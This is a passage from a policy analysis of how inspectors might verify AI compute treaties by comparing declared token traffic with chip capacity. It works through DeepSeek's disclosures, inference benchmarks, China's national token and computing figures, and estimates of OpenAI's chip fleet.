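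Demand also shifts over longer periods. In the year of traffic that *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) studied, the daily and weekly cycles persisted while daily requests rose through mid-2025, peaked around late summer and autumn, and declined into early 2026. The normal share of idle chips therefore varies by season as well as by hour, so inspectors could not determine it from a single month of good data. The number of models in use each day also grew from fewer than 100 to a peak of more than 400. DeepSeek's balance needed only one pair of speeds because V3 and R1 are so alike, but a balance for the platform in the paper could need hundreds of pairs.

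### What DeepSeek left out

The overview covers only the chips that served users. It does not report how many chips DeepSeek owned, what the nodes did after they stopped serving users, or how much computing its research used. *DeepSeek's 'Theoretical' Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025), a commentary on the American financial advisers' site Advisor Perspectives, pointed out that the profit calculation seemed to omit research and training, and contrasted DeepSeek's openness with the reticence of its American competitors. Both points are fair, but for a treaty the omissions matter most.

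The disclosure also predates DeepSeek's V4 models, introduced in *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026). V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights for each token and V4-Flash uses 13 billion, compared with V3's 37 billion. A Pro token therefore takes almost four times as much arithmetic as a Flash token, so inspectors would need to know which model produced the tokens an operator declares.

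Two weeks after the V4 preview came out, DeepSeek also changed how it generated text. *DSpark* (2026) describes the new method, in which a quick procedure drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. At the same total output, users received text 60% to 85% faster. An operator could instead use some of that gain to produce more tokens per chip, and a speed that inspectors measured on release day would then be wrong before the first monthly balance.

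The mix of traffic has changed too. DeepSeek handled 3.6 input tokens for every output token. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) studied a platform with more than 10,000 GPUs that serves AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. The platform's median request had 70,026 input tokens and its median reply had 188. For traffic like that, a comparison of tokens with chips would depend heavily on how much of the input came from the cache, which mattered less for DeepSeek's chat traffic.

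No operator appears to have since published its total tokens and total chips for the same day. A July 2026 copy of DeepSeek's index lists nothing newer. The agent platform's operators kept their exact cluster sizes and total traffic confidential, and other companies have the same commercial reasons to do so. Inspectors would probably have to obtain these figures under a confidentiality agreement, in which case outside researchers could not check the calculations.

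## Speed benchmarks, and why one chip has no single token rate

Testing DeepSeek's figures required a speed from another source. Two public benchmarks provide speeds for many chips and models. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes MLPerf Inference. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the H100 page used in the DeepSeek comparison, publishes InferenceX, formerly InferenceMAX. Both benchmarks give a range of speeds for each chip, and the range can be wide enough that a busy fleet appears idle, depending on which speed is used.

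### Who publishes the speeds

MLCommons has more than 125 member organisations. Chipmakers and cloud companies help write the rules for the MLPerf tests, run the tests on their own systems, and submit the results for peer review and audit. When MLCommons (2026) released version 6.0 in April, the working group's two co-chairs were engineers at Dell and AMD. AMD and NVIDIA advertise their part in creating MLPerf Endpoints, a newer test that measures a service through its public interface.

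Companies submit results to sell chips, so they tune their systems heavily and choose tests that suit them. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) called the April results only partially comparable because NVIDIA, AMD and Intel used different systems, models and scenarios.

SemiAnalysis runs its own tests continuously and describes them as vendor neutral. It says participants in other benchmarks often submit software built for the test, so the results don't reflect real-world speeds. SemiAnalysis has commercial interests too, and its *InferenceX Articles* (2026) promote its paid estimates of chip shipments alongside the results. But it doesn't sell chips, so it has less reason to favor a particular one.

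Vendors look for the highest speed their chips can reach, so their benchmark results are useful to inspectors who want an upper limit but are a poor guide to the speed an ordinary operator gets.

### Arithmetic limits reading, and memory limits writing

When a model reads input, each fetch of the weights serves thousands of tokens, so the limit is how fast the chip can multiply. With the usual two operations per weight for each token, as in *A Task Decomposition and Planning Framework for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), that limit is:

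**Input tokens per second ≤ peak FLOP per second ÷ (2 × number of weights)**

At each step of writing, which gives every user one token, the chip has to fetch the weights again. It also has to fetch each user's key-value cache, the intermediate results it has stored from that user's conversation so far. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read all this:

**Time per step ≥ (size of weights + users × size of one user's cache) ÷ memory bandwidth**

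**Output tokens per second = users ÷ time per step**

The arithmetic limit also applies when a model writes, and whichever limit is lower sets the speed. Engineers call this the roofline model, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to explain why so much of a chip's advertised arithmetic capacity goes unused during writing.

One example is Qwen3-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights made by the Chinese company Alibaba, running on a server with eight NVIDIA A100 chips. According to *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), an A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations and reads 2,039 GB from memory per second. At 16-bit precision, each weight takes two bytes, so the weights take up about 64 GB. *PipeMax* (2026) puts the cache for 512 users with 1,024 tokens each at about 133 GB, or 0.26 GB per user.

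Each token needs 64 billion operations, so one chip can read at most 4,875 input tokens per second. The limits for writing depend on how many users share the server:

| Users at once | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 GB | 254 | 32 | 0.7% |
| 32 | 72 GB | 226 | 900 | 19% |
| 128 | 97 GB | 168 | 2,700 | 55% |
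| 512 | 197 GB | 76 | 4,900 | 100% |

These rates are upper limits because they assume that the eight chips divide the work perfectly and lose no time communicating. A real server would be slower. The same chip running the same model can be 150 times faster in one row than in another. The utilization column covers roughly the range that Baker and colleagues gave for real workloads.

The first extra users barely lengthen each step, because the weights make up most of the data. Later users lengthen it more through their caches, and by 512 users arithmetic sets the limit. Measurements on real chips show a similar pattern. In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025), larger batches raised throughput by less and less while each reply became slower. *SLIM* (2026) attributes the plateau under heavy loads mainly to memory: reads averaged close to 80% of the available bandwidth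 and often peaked near 100%.

Longer conversations also reduce output. If each of the 128 users had 8,192 tokens of conversation, the server would have to read 330 GB per step, and output would fall from 2,700 to about 790 tokens per second per chip. Inspectors who knew the model, the chip and the batch size would still overestimate output by a factor of more than three if they assumed short conversations.

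### What else changes the cost of a token

Operators can store a model's weights at lower precision, using fewer bits per weight, so the chips have less data to read for each token. SemiAnalysis gives the example of GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights from the Chinese company Z.ai. The chips read about 42 GB per output token at 8-bit precision and 21 GB at 4-bit. For a single user on a server with eight NVIDIA B200s, memory bandwidth therefore limits output to about 1,500 tokens per second at 8-bit and 3,000 at 4-bit.

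GLM-5 reads only 42 GB of weights per token because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. A model of the same size that used every weight would read 744 GB at 8-bit precision. This advantage shrinks when many users share a chip, because their tokens go to different experts and the chip has to read more of them.

Rack-scale systems reduce that problem. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 links 72 chips closely enough for an operator to spread the experts across them. Each chip then loads fewer experts and uses each one for more users. NVIDIA claims that this rack, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, serves up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as its older H200 chips. Some of that gain comes from newer chips and some from the links between them, and a count of chips leaves out the links.

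Speculative decoding, the technique behind DeepSeek's speed-up after V4, drafts tokens ahead and then checks them, using arithmetic capacity that small batches leave idle. NVIDIA's entry in the April round used it to guess up to three extra tokens at a time. The speed gain depends on how often the guesses are right, so it varies with the text users ask for.

Cached input can distort the balance most for AI agents, which resend a long history with every request. SemiAnalysis is building a test from recorded coding sessions in which the median request has 140,000 input tokens, up to 99.2% of which could come from the cache. At 99.2%, the chips would have to process only 1,120 new input tokens. At 95%, they would have to process 7,000, more than six times as many. A state that reported a slightly lower cache share than the true one could therefore claim to have spent much more chip time on users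 than it did.

### What the benchmarks measured

The table shows how much tokens per second per chip varied in published results when only one condition, or nearly only one, changed. The reply-speed figures come from SemiAnalysis, and the others come from NVIDIA's accounts of MLPerf rounds, including its comparison of chip generations. In MLPerf's server test, requests arrive over time and replies must meet a deadline. In the offline test, all requests are available at the start and there is no deadline.

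| What changed | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply speed, one SemiAnalysis configuration (260 or 25 tokens per second per user) | 200 | 5,900 | 30 |
| Reply speed, DeepSeek-R1 on H100 (50 per user, or the fastest setting) | 74 | 1,376 | 19 |
| Chip generation, DeepSeek-R1 server test (H200 or GB300) | 556 | 2,907 | 5.2 |
| Software, DeepSeek-R1 on GB300, server test (September 2025 or April 2026) | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.8 |
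| Software, DeepSeek-R1 on GB300, offline test (same dates) | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.7 |
| Software, Llama 3.1 405B on GB300, offline test (same dates) | 224 | 271 | 1.2 |
| System, DeepSeek-R1 on GB300, server test, April 2026 (four racks or one) | 5,400 | 8,064 | 1.5 |

MLCommons has not verified the H200 result, and it does not treat speed per chip as a primary metric. NVIDIA calculates its per-chip figures by dividing a system's total output by its number of chips. The four-rack figure is NVIDIA's total of 1,555,110 tokens per second divided by 288 chips.

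The software rows matter most for an agreement, because inspectors would see no change in the hardware. NVIDIA credits the DeepSeek-R1 gains to faster low-level programs and a better division of work between chips. The cloud company Nebius, not NVIDIA, achieved the 8,064, so the operator's skill may also have contributed. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's software raised speeds by up to a further 1.6 times by the September round.

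The best per-chip server result for DeepSeek-R1 in September was 5.7 times the best result a year earlier, according to electrikman.ru's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026), a Russian report on the MLPerf Inference 6.1 round. MLCommons attributed the increase to a combination of new chips, lower precision and better software.

The newest results, from the first full version of MLPerf Endpoints, cover agents with long histories. NVIDIA (2026) reports that 48 GB300 chips running Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, produced 2,210 tokens per second at a little over 50 tokens per second per user. That is 46 per chip, compared with 8,064 for DeepSeek-R1 on the same chip type. NVIDIA's new Rubin chips reached about 1,294 each at a similar reply speed, but MLCommons had not yet verified that result. An inspector who knew only that a state had GB300s could misestimate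 its token output by a factor of more than a hundred.

Measured speeds can also fall far below the physical limit. For GLM-5 at 8-bit precision on eight B200s, memory limits a single user to about 1,500 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis measured 494 with TileRT, a specialised program that serves one user at a time, and 136 with the best conventional software it had tested at that precision. Most of the shortfall comes from the delay in starting and coordinating thousands of small programs on the chips.

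### How wrong an inspector could be

For the same chip and model, reply speed alone can change throughput by a factor of 20 to 30. Inspectors who know only the chip and the model could therefore be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction, even if they choose the geometric mean of the highest and lowest rates. Not knowing whether the software is old or new can widen that to about nine.

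In the toy fleet, a factor of five would mean the declared traffic needed anywhere from 10 million to 250 million chip-hours. The whole fleet could supply only 72 million, so the balance would be equally consistent with a nearly idle fleet and an invented traffic figure.

Knowing the precision, batch size and share of cached input would remove most of that uncertainty. The remaining differences come mainly from software and system layout, and in the table the fastest results are 1.2 to 2.8 times the slowest. A middle estimate could then be wrong by about 10% in the best case and by a factor of about 1.7 in the worst. For the toy fleet, the worst case means the true need could be anywhere from 30 million to 83 million chip-hours.

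This is a rough estimate from a handful of results, most of them published by a vendor. It may be slightly too high, because MLPerf lets submitters choose their batch size, and some of the software gain may have come from larger batches. It may also be too low, because the MLPerf tests fix the length and type of request, while real requests vary. Conversation length alone made more than a threefold difference in the Qwen example, so inspectors would need to know that too.

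### Assuming the best published speed

Inspectors could assume that every chip runs as fast as the best published result for that chip model, instead of choosing a middle figure. This would apply Baker and colleagues' recommendation to use high estimates as protection against hidden capacity.

Using a single token rate could also make an honest state look as if it were hiding something. Suppose a state has 100,000 GB300 chips that spend all their time serving DeepSeek-R1 with the software of September 2025, at 2,907 tokens per second each. If inspectors assume the April 2026 speed of 8,064, the reported traffic accounts for only 36% of the fleet, and the state has to explain 64,000 chips that were in fact busy. The gap would be even larger for an operator that sells very fast replies. If inspectors assumed the speed at the high end of SemiAnalysis's range, a chip at the other end, writing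 200 tokens per second, would get credit for about 3% of its time.

The protection also fails if a state's software is better than anything public. A state that already had the April software in September 2025 could have served its declared traffic with 36% of its chips and used the rest for training, and inspectors using the September benchmark would have found no gap. DeepSeek had such a lead before it released its software, judging by the fivefold gain in LMSYS's tests.

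The assumed speed also goes out of date. MLPerf used to publish results every six months, but MLCommons (2026) decided this was too slow for generative AI and planned to accept Endpoints results at any time. An agreement would have to specify which date's results apply. If operators get a year to install new software before inspectors raise the assumed speed, those who update right away have hidden capacity for a year. Without a grace period, honest operators have to explain a gap whenever a vendor publishes a better result.

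Inspectors would avoid the largest source of false accusations if they assumed a chip throughput that matched the service's reply speed. MLPerf Endpoints publishes throughput at several reply speeds and includes only measured results. Inspectors could use a declared service as ordinary customers, time its replies and look up the best throughput at that speed. If customers really receive 260 tokens per second, the operator cannot be running the large batches that produce 5,900 tokens per second per chip. An operator could still cheat, for example by giving fast replies to accounts it suspected of belonging to inspectors and serving everyone else in large batches. But the check would replace a thirtyfold range in assumed throughput with the much smaller differences due to software.

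Starting from a benchmark result works only for chips that appear in the benchmark. The April round of MLPerf Inference covered chips from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA. In *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, taekim reported that Google did not submit its current chip. Inspectors checking a fleet of Google's newest chips, or of Huawei's, would have no result from that round and would have to time the chips themselves.

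## China's national token count against its national computing capacity

China's government publishes the two figures this check compares, the number of tokens the country's AI services handle each day and the combined speed of its AI chips. Several agencies release these figures, mostly at press conferences and trade fairs, and they don't always match. They show what a national declaration might look like, though they weren't designed for checking an agreement.

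### The token count

Most of the token figures come from the National Data Administration (NDA), the agency in charge of China's data policy. Zhang (2026) reported several of them from a speech by the NDA's head, Liu Liehong, and Tang (2026) reported the figure for the start of 2025. *China accelerates rollout of 'token factories' to drive AI economy* (2026), from the Emirati news agency WAM, gives the NDA's figure for June 2026.

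| Date | Tokens per day | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion | NDA |
| Early 2025 | over 1 trillion | NDA |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | NDA |
| March 2026 | over 140 trillion | NDA |
| June 2026 | over 500 trillion | NDA |
| June 2026 | about 500 trillion | CAICT |
| June 2026 | over 175 trillion | CCID |

CAICT and CCID are both research institutes under the industry ministry, yet their June figures differ by a factor of almost three. IT之家's *中国信通院：6 月国内词元日均消耗量约 500 万亿* (2026) reports that CAICT put June use at about 500 trillion tokens a day, nearly four times the level of December 2025. That implies more than 125 trillion tokens a day in December, at least a quarter above the NDA's 100 trillion.

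CCID's figure, from IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026), is the hardest to believe. TMTPOST's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026) reported that ByteDance claimed 180 trillion tokens a day in June for its Doubao model alone. CCID may have used an old figure or a narrower definition.

The national figure has barely changed since. 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026), a news item from 17 November, puts it at over 500 trillion tokens a day. China Telecom, a state-owned operator, reported more than 120 trillion tokens for the whole of October, or about 3.9 trillion a day, according to 杨's *中国电信董事长柯瑞文：10月Token调用规模超120万亿* (2026). Mistaking that monthly total for a daily figure would attribute almost a quarter of the country's traffic to one company.

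The annual total provides a check on the daily figures. Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026) gives the total from an NDA survey, which averages 58 trillion tokens a day. If daily use had climbed from 1 trillion to 100 trillion in equal steps, the average would have been about 50 trillion. If it had grown by the same percentage every day, the average would have been only about 21 trillion. Use must therefore have risen unusually fast early in the year, or the daily and annual figures cover different things. *2026年中国词元经济产业链全景分析报告* (2026), from the consultancy iiMedia (艾媒咨询), puts the annual total at 24.6 quadrillion, 17% above the official figure.

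### What a Chinese token includes

When officials announced these figures, they did not say whether cached input was counted. It probably was, since companies usually charge for it, though at a discount. Cached input made up 44% of all tokens on the day for which DeepSeek published data.

The count also seems to include more than text, since WAM describes tokens as what a model consumes when it generates code, images or video. Video models commonly process the same material many times to produce a clip, so a video token can require a very different amount of computation from a text token.

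Internal use also complicates the comparison, because a model writes its practice answers during reinforcement learning through ordinary inference. If China's total includes those answers, the declared traffic already includes some training work.

An inspector can learn very little about the chips a country needs from even an exact count of its AI users. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025, and Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) gives more than 700 million at the end of June. Dividing the NDA's tokens by those users gives about 166,000 tokens per person per day in December and 714,000 in June. The June figure is roughly the length of five novels, far more text than people get through by chatting with an assistant, so most of the traffic must come from software: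 agents, automated business jobs, and long documents that a model reads again with every request.

### The capacity count

China reports the total capacity of its AI chips as "intelligent computing capacity", measured in PFLOPS or EFLOPS. One PFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second, and one EFLOPS is a thousand PFLOPS. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision, so each PFLOPS in the Chinese figures is roughly equivalent to one H100.

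The NDA put the total at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body. Hu Jianbo, who heads the NDA's research institute, put it at 2.4 million at the end of June 2026, up 50.9% (Internet Info Agency, 2026).

The industry ministry has its own series. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) reported 2,185 EFLOPS for the same date, 9% below Hu's figure. The difference is equivalent to about 215,000 H100s, roughly a hundred times the 2,048 chips of similar arithmetic speed that DeepSeek used to train V3. The two figures come from parts of the same government that have no evident reason to mislead each other.

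The ministry's latest capacity figure is 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September, reported in 新华网's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026). Capacity had grown 146% in a year, so comparing the token count with a capacity figure a few months old would give a badly wrong result.

Both agencies specify 16-bit precision. Chips that support 8-bit arithmetic typically do it about twice as fast, and Baker and colleagues use the H100's 8-bit speed in their cost estimate. An operator serving an 8-bit model therefore has about twice the capacity counted in the national figure. Inspectors would have to use the same precision to estimate the computation the tokens require and the capacity of the installed chips.

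The totals appear to count installed chips at their nominal speed, whether or not anyone uses them. The ministry also publishes an overall rate of 71.4%, which is the share of rack space that has equipment in it, even if that equipment is idle. CGTN Japanese's *中国のAI向け計算能力が2185EFLOPSに到達 人型ロボットは世界の過半数に* (2026) called this an operating rate, which a reader could easily mistake for the share of time the chips are busy.

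The government does not yet monitor all of this capacity itself. 高 and 向 (2026) reported in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* that the national monitoring platform covered 1.45 million of 2.45 million PFLOPS at the end of July. The state would have to rely on reports from operators and local governments for the remaining million PFLOPS, equal to about a million H100s.

### The national balance

Take 500 trillion tokens a day, which is 5.8 billion per second, and the 2.4 million PFLOPS of June. Assume that each token needs 80 billion operations. That corresponds to a model that uses 40 billion weights for each token, close to DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion. The share of capacity that the traffic needs is then:

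**Share needed = tokens per second × share not cached × FLOP per token ÷ (utilization × peak capacity)**

| | No cached tokens | 80% cached |
|---|---|---|
| Chips working at 100% of peak | 19% | 4% |
| Chips working at 10% of peak | 193% | 39% |

The table treats cached tokens as free, which is nearly right. In the top right-hand cell China has 96% of its capacity to spare, and in the bottom left-hand cell it has reported about twice as much traffic as its chips could handle. Neither utilization nor the cached share appears in any of the official figures. **A balance with this range cannot flag a violation, and it cannot clear China of one.**

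The bottom right-hand cell is perhaps the most realistic, because chips serving users rarely get near their peak and agents reuse a lot of text. But it is no firmer than the assumptions behind it. Changing one at a time gives:

| Change from the 39% case | Share of capacity needed |
|---|---|
| 95% cached | 10% |
| 60% cached | 77% |
| DeepSeek's V4-Flash for all traffic (26 billion FLOP per token) | 13% |
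| DeepSeek's V4-Pro for all traffic (98 billion FLOP per token) | 47% |
| CCID's 175 trillion tokens | 14% |
| The ministry's capacity figure | 42% |
| 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed | 19% |

The disagreement over capacity is large, but it matters far less than the others, and the cached share matters most. If the true share were 90% instead of 80%, the traffic would need 19% of capacity instead of 39%, and inspectors who assumed 80% would have counted about 460,000 free H100s as busy. In theory, those chips could provide the chip-hours used in V3's final training run in about six hours, and a tiny fraction of them, linked by a fast network, could repeat the run in a few months.

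Inspectors could narrow the range by basing their throughput estimate on reply speeds, which Chinese institutes already measure. CAICT found that public AI services wrote an average of 78 tokens per second in August 2026, about double the 2025 average. It also found that speeds for the same model could differ almost twofold between platforms, so inspectors could not rely on one national average. They also could not base the calculation on one model. China had 924 registered generative AI services by June, according to Global Times, and inspectors would have to group them at least by the size of the underlying model.

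### Three and a half times the tokens in three months

Between March and June, the NDA's token count rose about 3.6-fold, from 140 trillion to 500 trillion. Its capacity figure rose 51% over the whole half-year, so new chips cannot account for most of the increase in tokens.

虎嗅's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives 1,882 EFLOPS for March, which fits the ministry's series, so capacity grew by about 303 EFLOPS in the same three months. At 80 billion operations per token, the additional 360 trillion tokens a day would need about 333 EFLOPS even if every chip ran at its peak rate, which is more than the new chips could supply. At 10% of peak, the new chips could have handled about a tenth of the additional tokens.

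Most of the new tokens must therefore have needed little computing, been processed on chips that were idle before, or come from services that the March count left out. The growth of AI agents fits the first explanation, because agents can take much of their input from the cache. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) partly attributes the demand for computing to that growth.

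If nearly all the new tokens came from the cache, the increase would have an innocent explanation, but the balance would be wrong. Using the ministry's capacity figures and the same assumptions as in the 39% case, declared traffic would account for 14% of capacity in March and 42% in June. The chips would have done hardly any more work, so a treaty balance would have counted 28 percentage points of capacity as newly in use when they were as free in June as in March. An honest state could create this blind spot by accident, simply because its developers started using agents.

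Inspectors would want the March and June totals from each large company, with cached input, new input and output listed separately. They would also ask whether the surveyed companies or the definition of a token had changed. ByteDance's count would be a good place to start, since Doubao's 180 trillion tokens made up more than a third of the national total. Electricity bills and rental contracts should show whether sites that stood empty in the winter were now serving users.

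### How much of China's capacity sits idle

The best figure on idle chips comes from CAICT, which counted about 3.8 billion chip-hours on offer in 2025, of which 1.4 billion, or 36.8%, were used (reported in 赛格大道, 2026, *全国500座智算中心*). The hours on offer equal about 434,000 chips available all year. The ministry's growth rate implies a national stock of about 789 EFLOPS in the middle of 2025. CAICT's count would cover only about 55% of that stock if every chip in it were as fast as an H100, and less if the chips were slower.

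Commentators, including 郭 (2026) in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, have since treated 36.8% as the rate for the whole country. The true rate could be higher or lower, depending on who is missing from the count. It is probably higher if the count omits the big internet companies' own data centres. Alibaba's chief executive, for example, told investors that hardly a card in its cloud servers was idle.

Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, gave a second figure of just under 30% in a Shanghai talk reported by 虎嗅. He multiplied two averages: chips run at 0.6 of their nominal speed, and they are loaded to 0.5 of their capacity. The 0.6 resembles utilization and the 0.5 resembles busy time. The 0.6 looks high for chips that serve chat users, so Zhang may have measured speed against something other than the theoretical peak. The research institute of the server maker Inspur also arrived at about 30%, but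 the reports do not explain how.

Older claims are even weaker. In 2025, TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* repeated a claim that up to 80% of new capacity was unused. The claim came from MIT Technology Review, which had taken it from local Chinese publications, with no explanation of how the figure was calculated.

The 39% in the balance is close to CAICT's 36.8%, but this is a coincidence and doesn't show that serving users explains all the busy chips. The two figures cover different years and different sets of chips, and a small change in the cached share would change the 39% a lot. Guo, the author of the commentary, also estimates that training uses about a quarter of China's AI capacity. That training is legal now, but if China signed a ban on it, inspectors would expect those chips to go idle or switch to serving users, and would need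 a record of which happened.

The location of China's idle chips matters as much as their number. According to Guo, centres built with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are full, while most of those with lesser-known brands stand idle. Small sites are often empty because customers find their chips hard to program, which would also make these sites a poor base for a secret training run. The large sites are more worrying. CGTN Japanese reports that China has 52 AI centres with more than 10,000 chips each, and Guo gives server utilization of 25% to 40% at clusters of that size. If utilization here means the share of time that chips are busy, the 52 sites together had the equivalent of more than 300,000 idle chips. There are few enough of these sites for inspectors to visit them all.

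Electricity use provides a rough physical check. 财经网's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026) reports that China's internet data services used more than 60 billion kilowatt-hours in the year to mid-September, over 40% more than in the same period of 2025. AI capacity more than doubled over a similar span. Idle chips draw less power than busy ones, so the slower growth in electricity use could mean that many of the new chips were idle. It could also mean that AI was still a modest part of the sector's electricity use, or that the new chips were more efficient. Meter readings from individual sites would be far more informative than the national total.

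### Tokens and chips on different sides of the border

Comparing a country's token count with its computing capacity only makes sense if the chips included in that capacity produced the tokens, and in China's case other chips produced some of them.

Chinese companies rent and build a lot of computing capacity abroad, partly because they cannot get enough good chips at home. Saige Dadao, the Chinese publication that ran the article on half-empty centres, puts total investment in computing in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, at $49 billion. About a third of that investment has Chinese backing, including more than $2.1 billion from ByteDance. If ByteDance answers some Doubao requests from Malaysia and includes them in its 180 trillion tokens, China's token total includes tokens processed outside the country.

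Chinese models also run on servers outside China. Many are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. On OpenRouter, a platform that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, Chinese models handled 165.94 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, according to 經濟通's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%* (2026). That is about 24 trillion a day, or 5% of the national count. Some of these tokens were processed in China and some on foreign servers, but the platform's totals don't separate the two.

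Chinese computing centres also sell token-billed inference to customers abroad, according to Mondaq's *算力中心的MaaS服务合规进阶*, a legal guide for such centres. The guide warns that some centres sell computing without a licence, calling it a test or a pilot until they can get one. Official counts may entirely omit the tokens these unlicensed centres process.

The errors point in different directions:

| Traffic | Where the chips are | If China counts the tokens | If China leaves them out |
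|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers served from China | China | Correct | Busy chips look idle |
| Chinese users served from Malaysia | Malaysia | Idle chips in China look busy | Correct |
| Foreign company running a Chinese open-weight model | Abroad | Idle chips in China look busy | Correct |

The remedy is to count tokens in the country where the chips are, regardless of who owns the chips or sent the request. China would report tokens from sites on its territory, and Malaysia would report tokens from sites on its own, including ByteDance's. Company-wide figures such as Doubao's could be used in the balance only if the company broke them down by site. Malaysia would also have to join the agreement, or at least let inspectors in. Otherwise a Chinese company could train a model in Johor, and China's token count would still match its computing capacity.

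### Reasons to report high numbers

Zhang reports that no independent data was immediately available to verify the token figures. Chinese officials have reasons to favor large numbers even without a treaty. They present token use as evidence that AI is spreading through the economy, and the NDA's institute includes token services in its estimate of the size of China's data industry. In China Daily's *Data emerging as accelerator of AI, innovation, report says* (2026), a deputy head of the internet regulator calls tokens a new way to observe how active AI is and how deeply it has entered industry. Companies also want high counts, which attract customers and investors.

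Local officials have similar reasons to exaggerate capacity. Saige Dadao reports that local governments judge computing projects by investment, racks and PFLOPS, while potential customers care about chip-hours and the cost of inference. Overstated capacity widens the unexplained gap and overstated traffic narrows it, so the two exaggerations partly cancel. An inspector who saw a plausible gap could not tell whether both figures were right or both were inflated.

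Under a treaty, unexplained capacity would raise questions, so local governments would have reason to report fewer PFLOPS, perhaps by leaving out chips that nobody had plugged in. The incentive to report more tokens would grow. Inspectors would therefore need to check individual token claims against real output, and they could start with sites where one operator controls all the chips.

### A claim about a single site

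Beijing's first "token factory" is a data centre built to sell tokens. In July 2026, Beijing Daily's *Beijing's First Token Factory Reaches Daily Capacity of 1.4 Trillion Tokens* (2026) put its capacity at more than 1.4 trillion tokens a day, with a goal of 10 trillion. By October, WAM was reporting "up to" 1.4 trillion. Both figures describe what the plant could produce, not what it has served.

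The claim implies a number of chips that inspectors could count. A rate of 1.4 trillion tokens a day is 16 million per second. Under the assumptions used for the national balance, including 80% cached input and chips working at 10% of peak, the plant would need about 2,600 H100s or their equivalent. With no cached input it would need about 13,000, a difference large enough for a visitor to see by walking through the building.

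Inspectors could then send the plant a full day's load of test requests, time how long it takes to process them, and read the electricity meter. This would measure the throughput of the plant's own chips and software, which no public benchmark can supply. China's government has promised standards for measuring the productivity and energy efficiency of its token factories, which would make the test easier to repeat elsewhere. It would take about 360 plants of this size to produce the national total.

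## OpenAI's fleet, where user traffic explains only part of the chips

China publishes national totals for tokens and capacity, but AI companies more often advertise how many people use their products. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, regularly announces its number of weekly users, and outsiders have estimated how many chips it uses. The company doesn't publish a running total of its tokens, so an inspector would have to estimate its traffic from the number of users and guesses about what each user does.

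### Estimating the chips from electricity

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated OpenAI's fleet at 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. One H100 equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The fleet had grown from 103,000 at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

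The estimate starts from electricity, because OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch assumes that each year's additions had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales at about that time. Including the rest of the server and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a newer GB200 about 2,090, but the GB200 does 2.53 times as much arithmetic. The mix therefore matters a lot, since a 1.9-gigawatt fleet would equal 1.3 million H100s if it had only the older chips and 2.3 million if it had only the newer ones.

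Epoch also allows a 10% chance that OpenAI's figures include cooling and other building loads, which would leave less power for chips. To check its estimate, Epoch converted OpenAI's reported 2025 spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion, into chips at market rents. The result was 1.64 million chips, close to the first estimate. For 2024 the two methods were further apart, at 506,000 and 384,000. Both rely on OpenAI's own figures, so comparing them would not reveal whether the company had misreported its power and spending consistently.

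Epoch has no formal estimate for 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year, about triple the 2025 figure. Epoch infers that capacity will more than triple. If capacity triples or quadruples over the year at a steady rate, OpenAI had between 4 and 4.9 million H100 equivalents at the end of September. The calculation below uses 4.5 million.

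### From users to tokens

For people who chat with the model, the sum is:

**New tokens per week = weekly users × messages per user × new tokens per message**

New tokens exclude cached input and include hidden reasoning. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people, or 8.5% of weekly users, paid for ChatGPT in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Czech news report *Růst tržeb OpenAI zrychluje, provozní ztráta ale dál roste* (e15). That implies about 1.2 billion weekly users.

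Business customers mostly reach the models through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software send requests. OpenAI (2025) said the API handled 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, or 8.6 trillion a day. The third group uses agents for programming and office work. Sacra, an investor research firm, put the number of weekly users of OpenAI's coding and work products at 20 million in August 2026.

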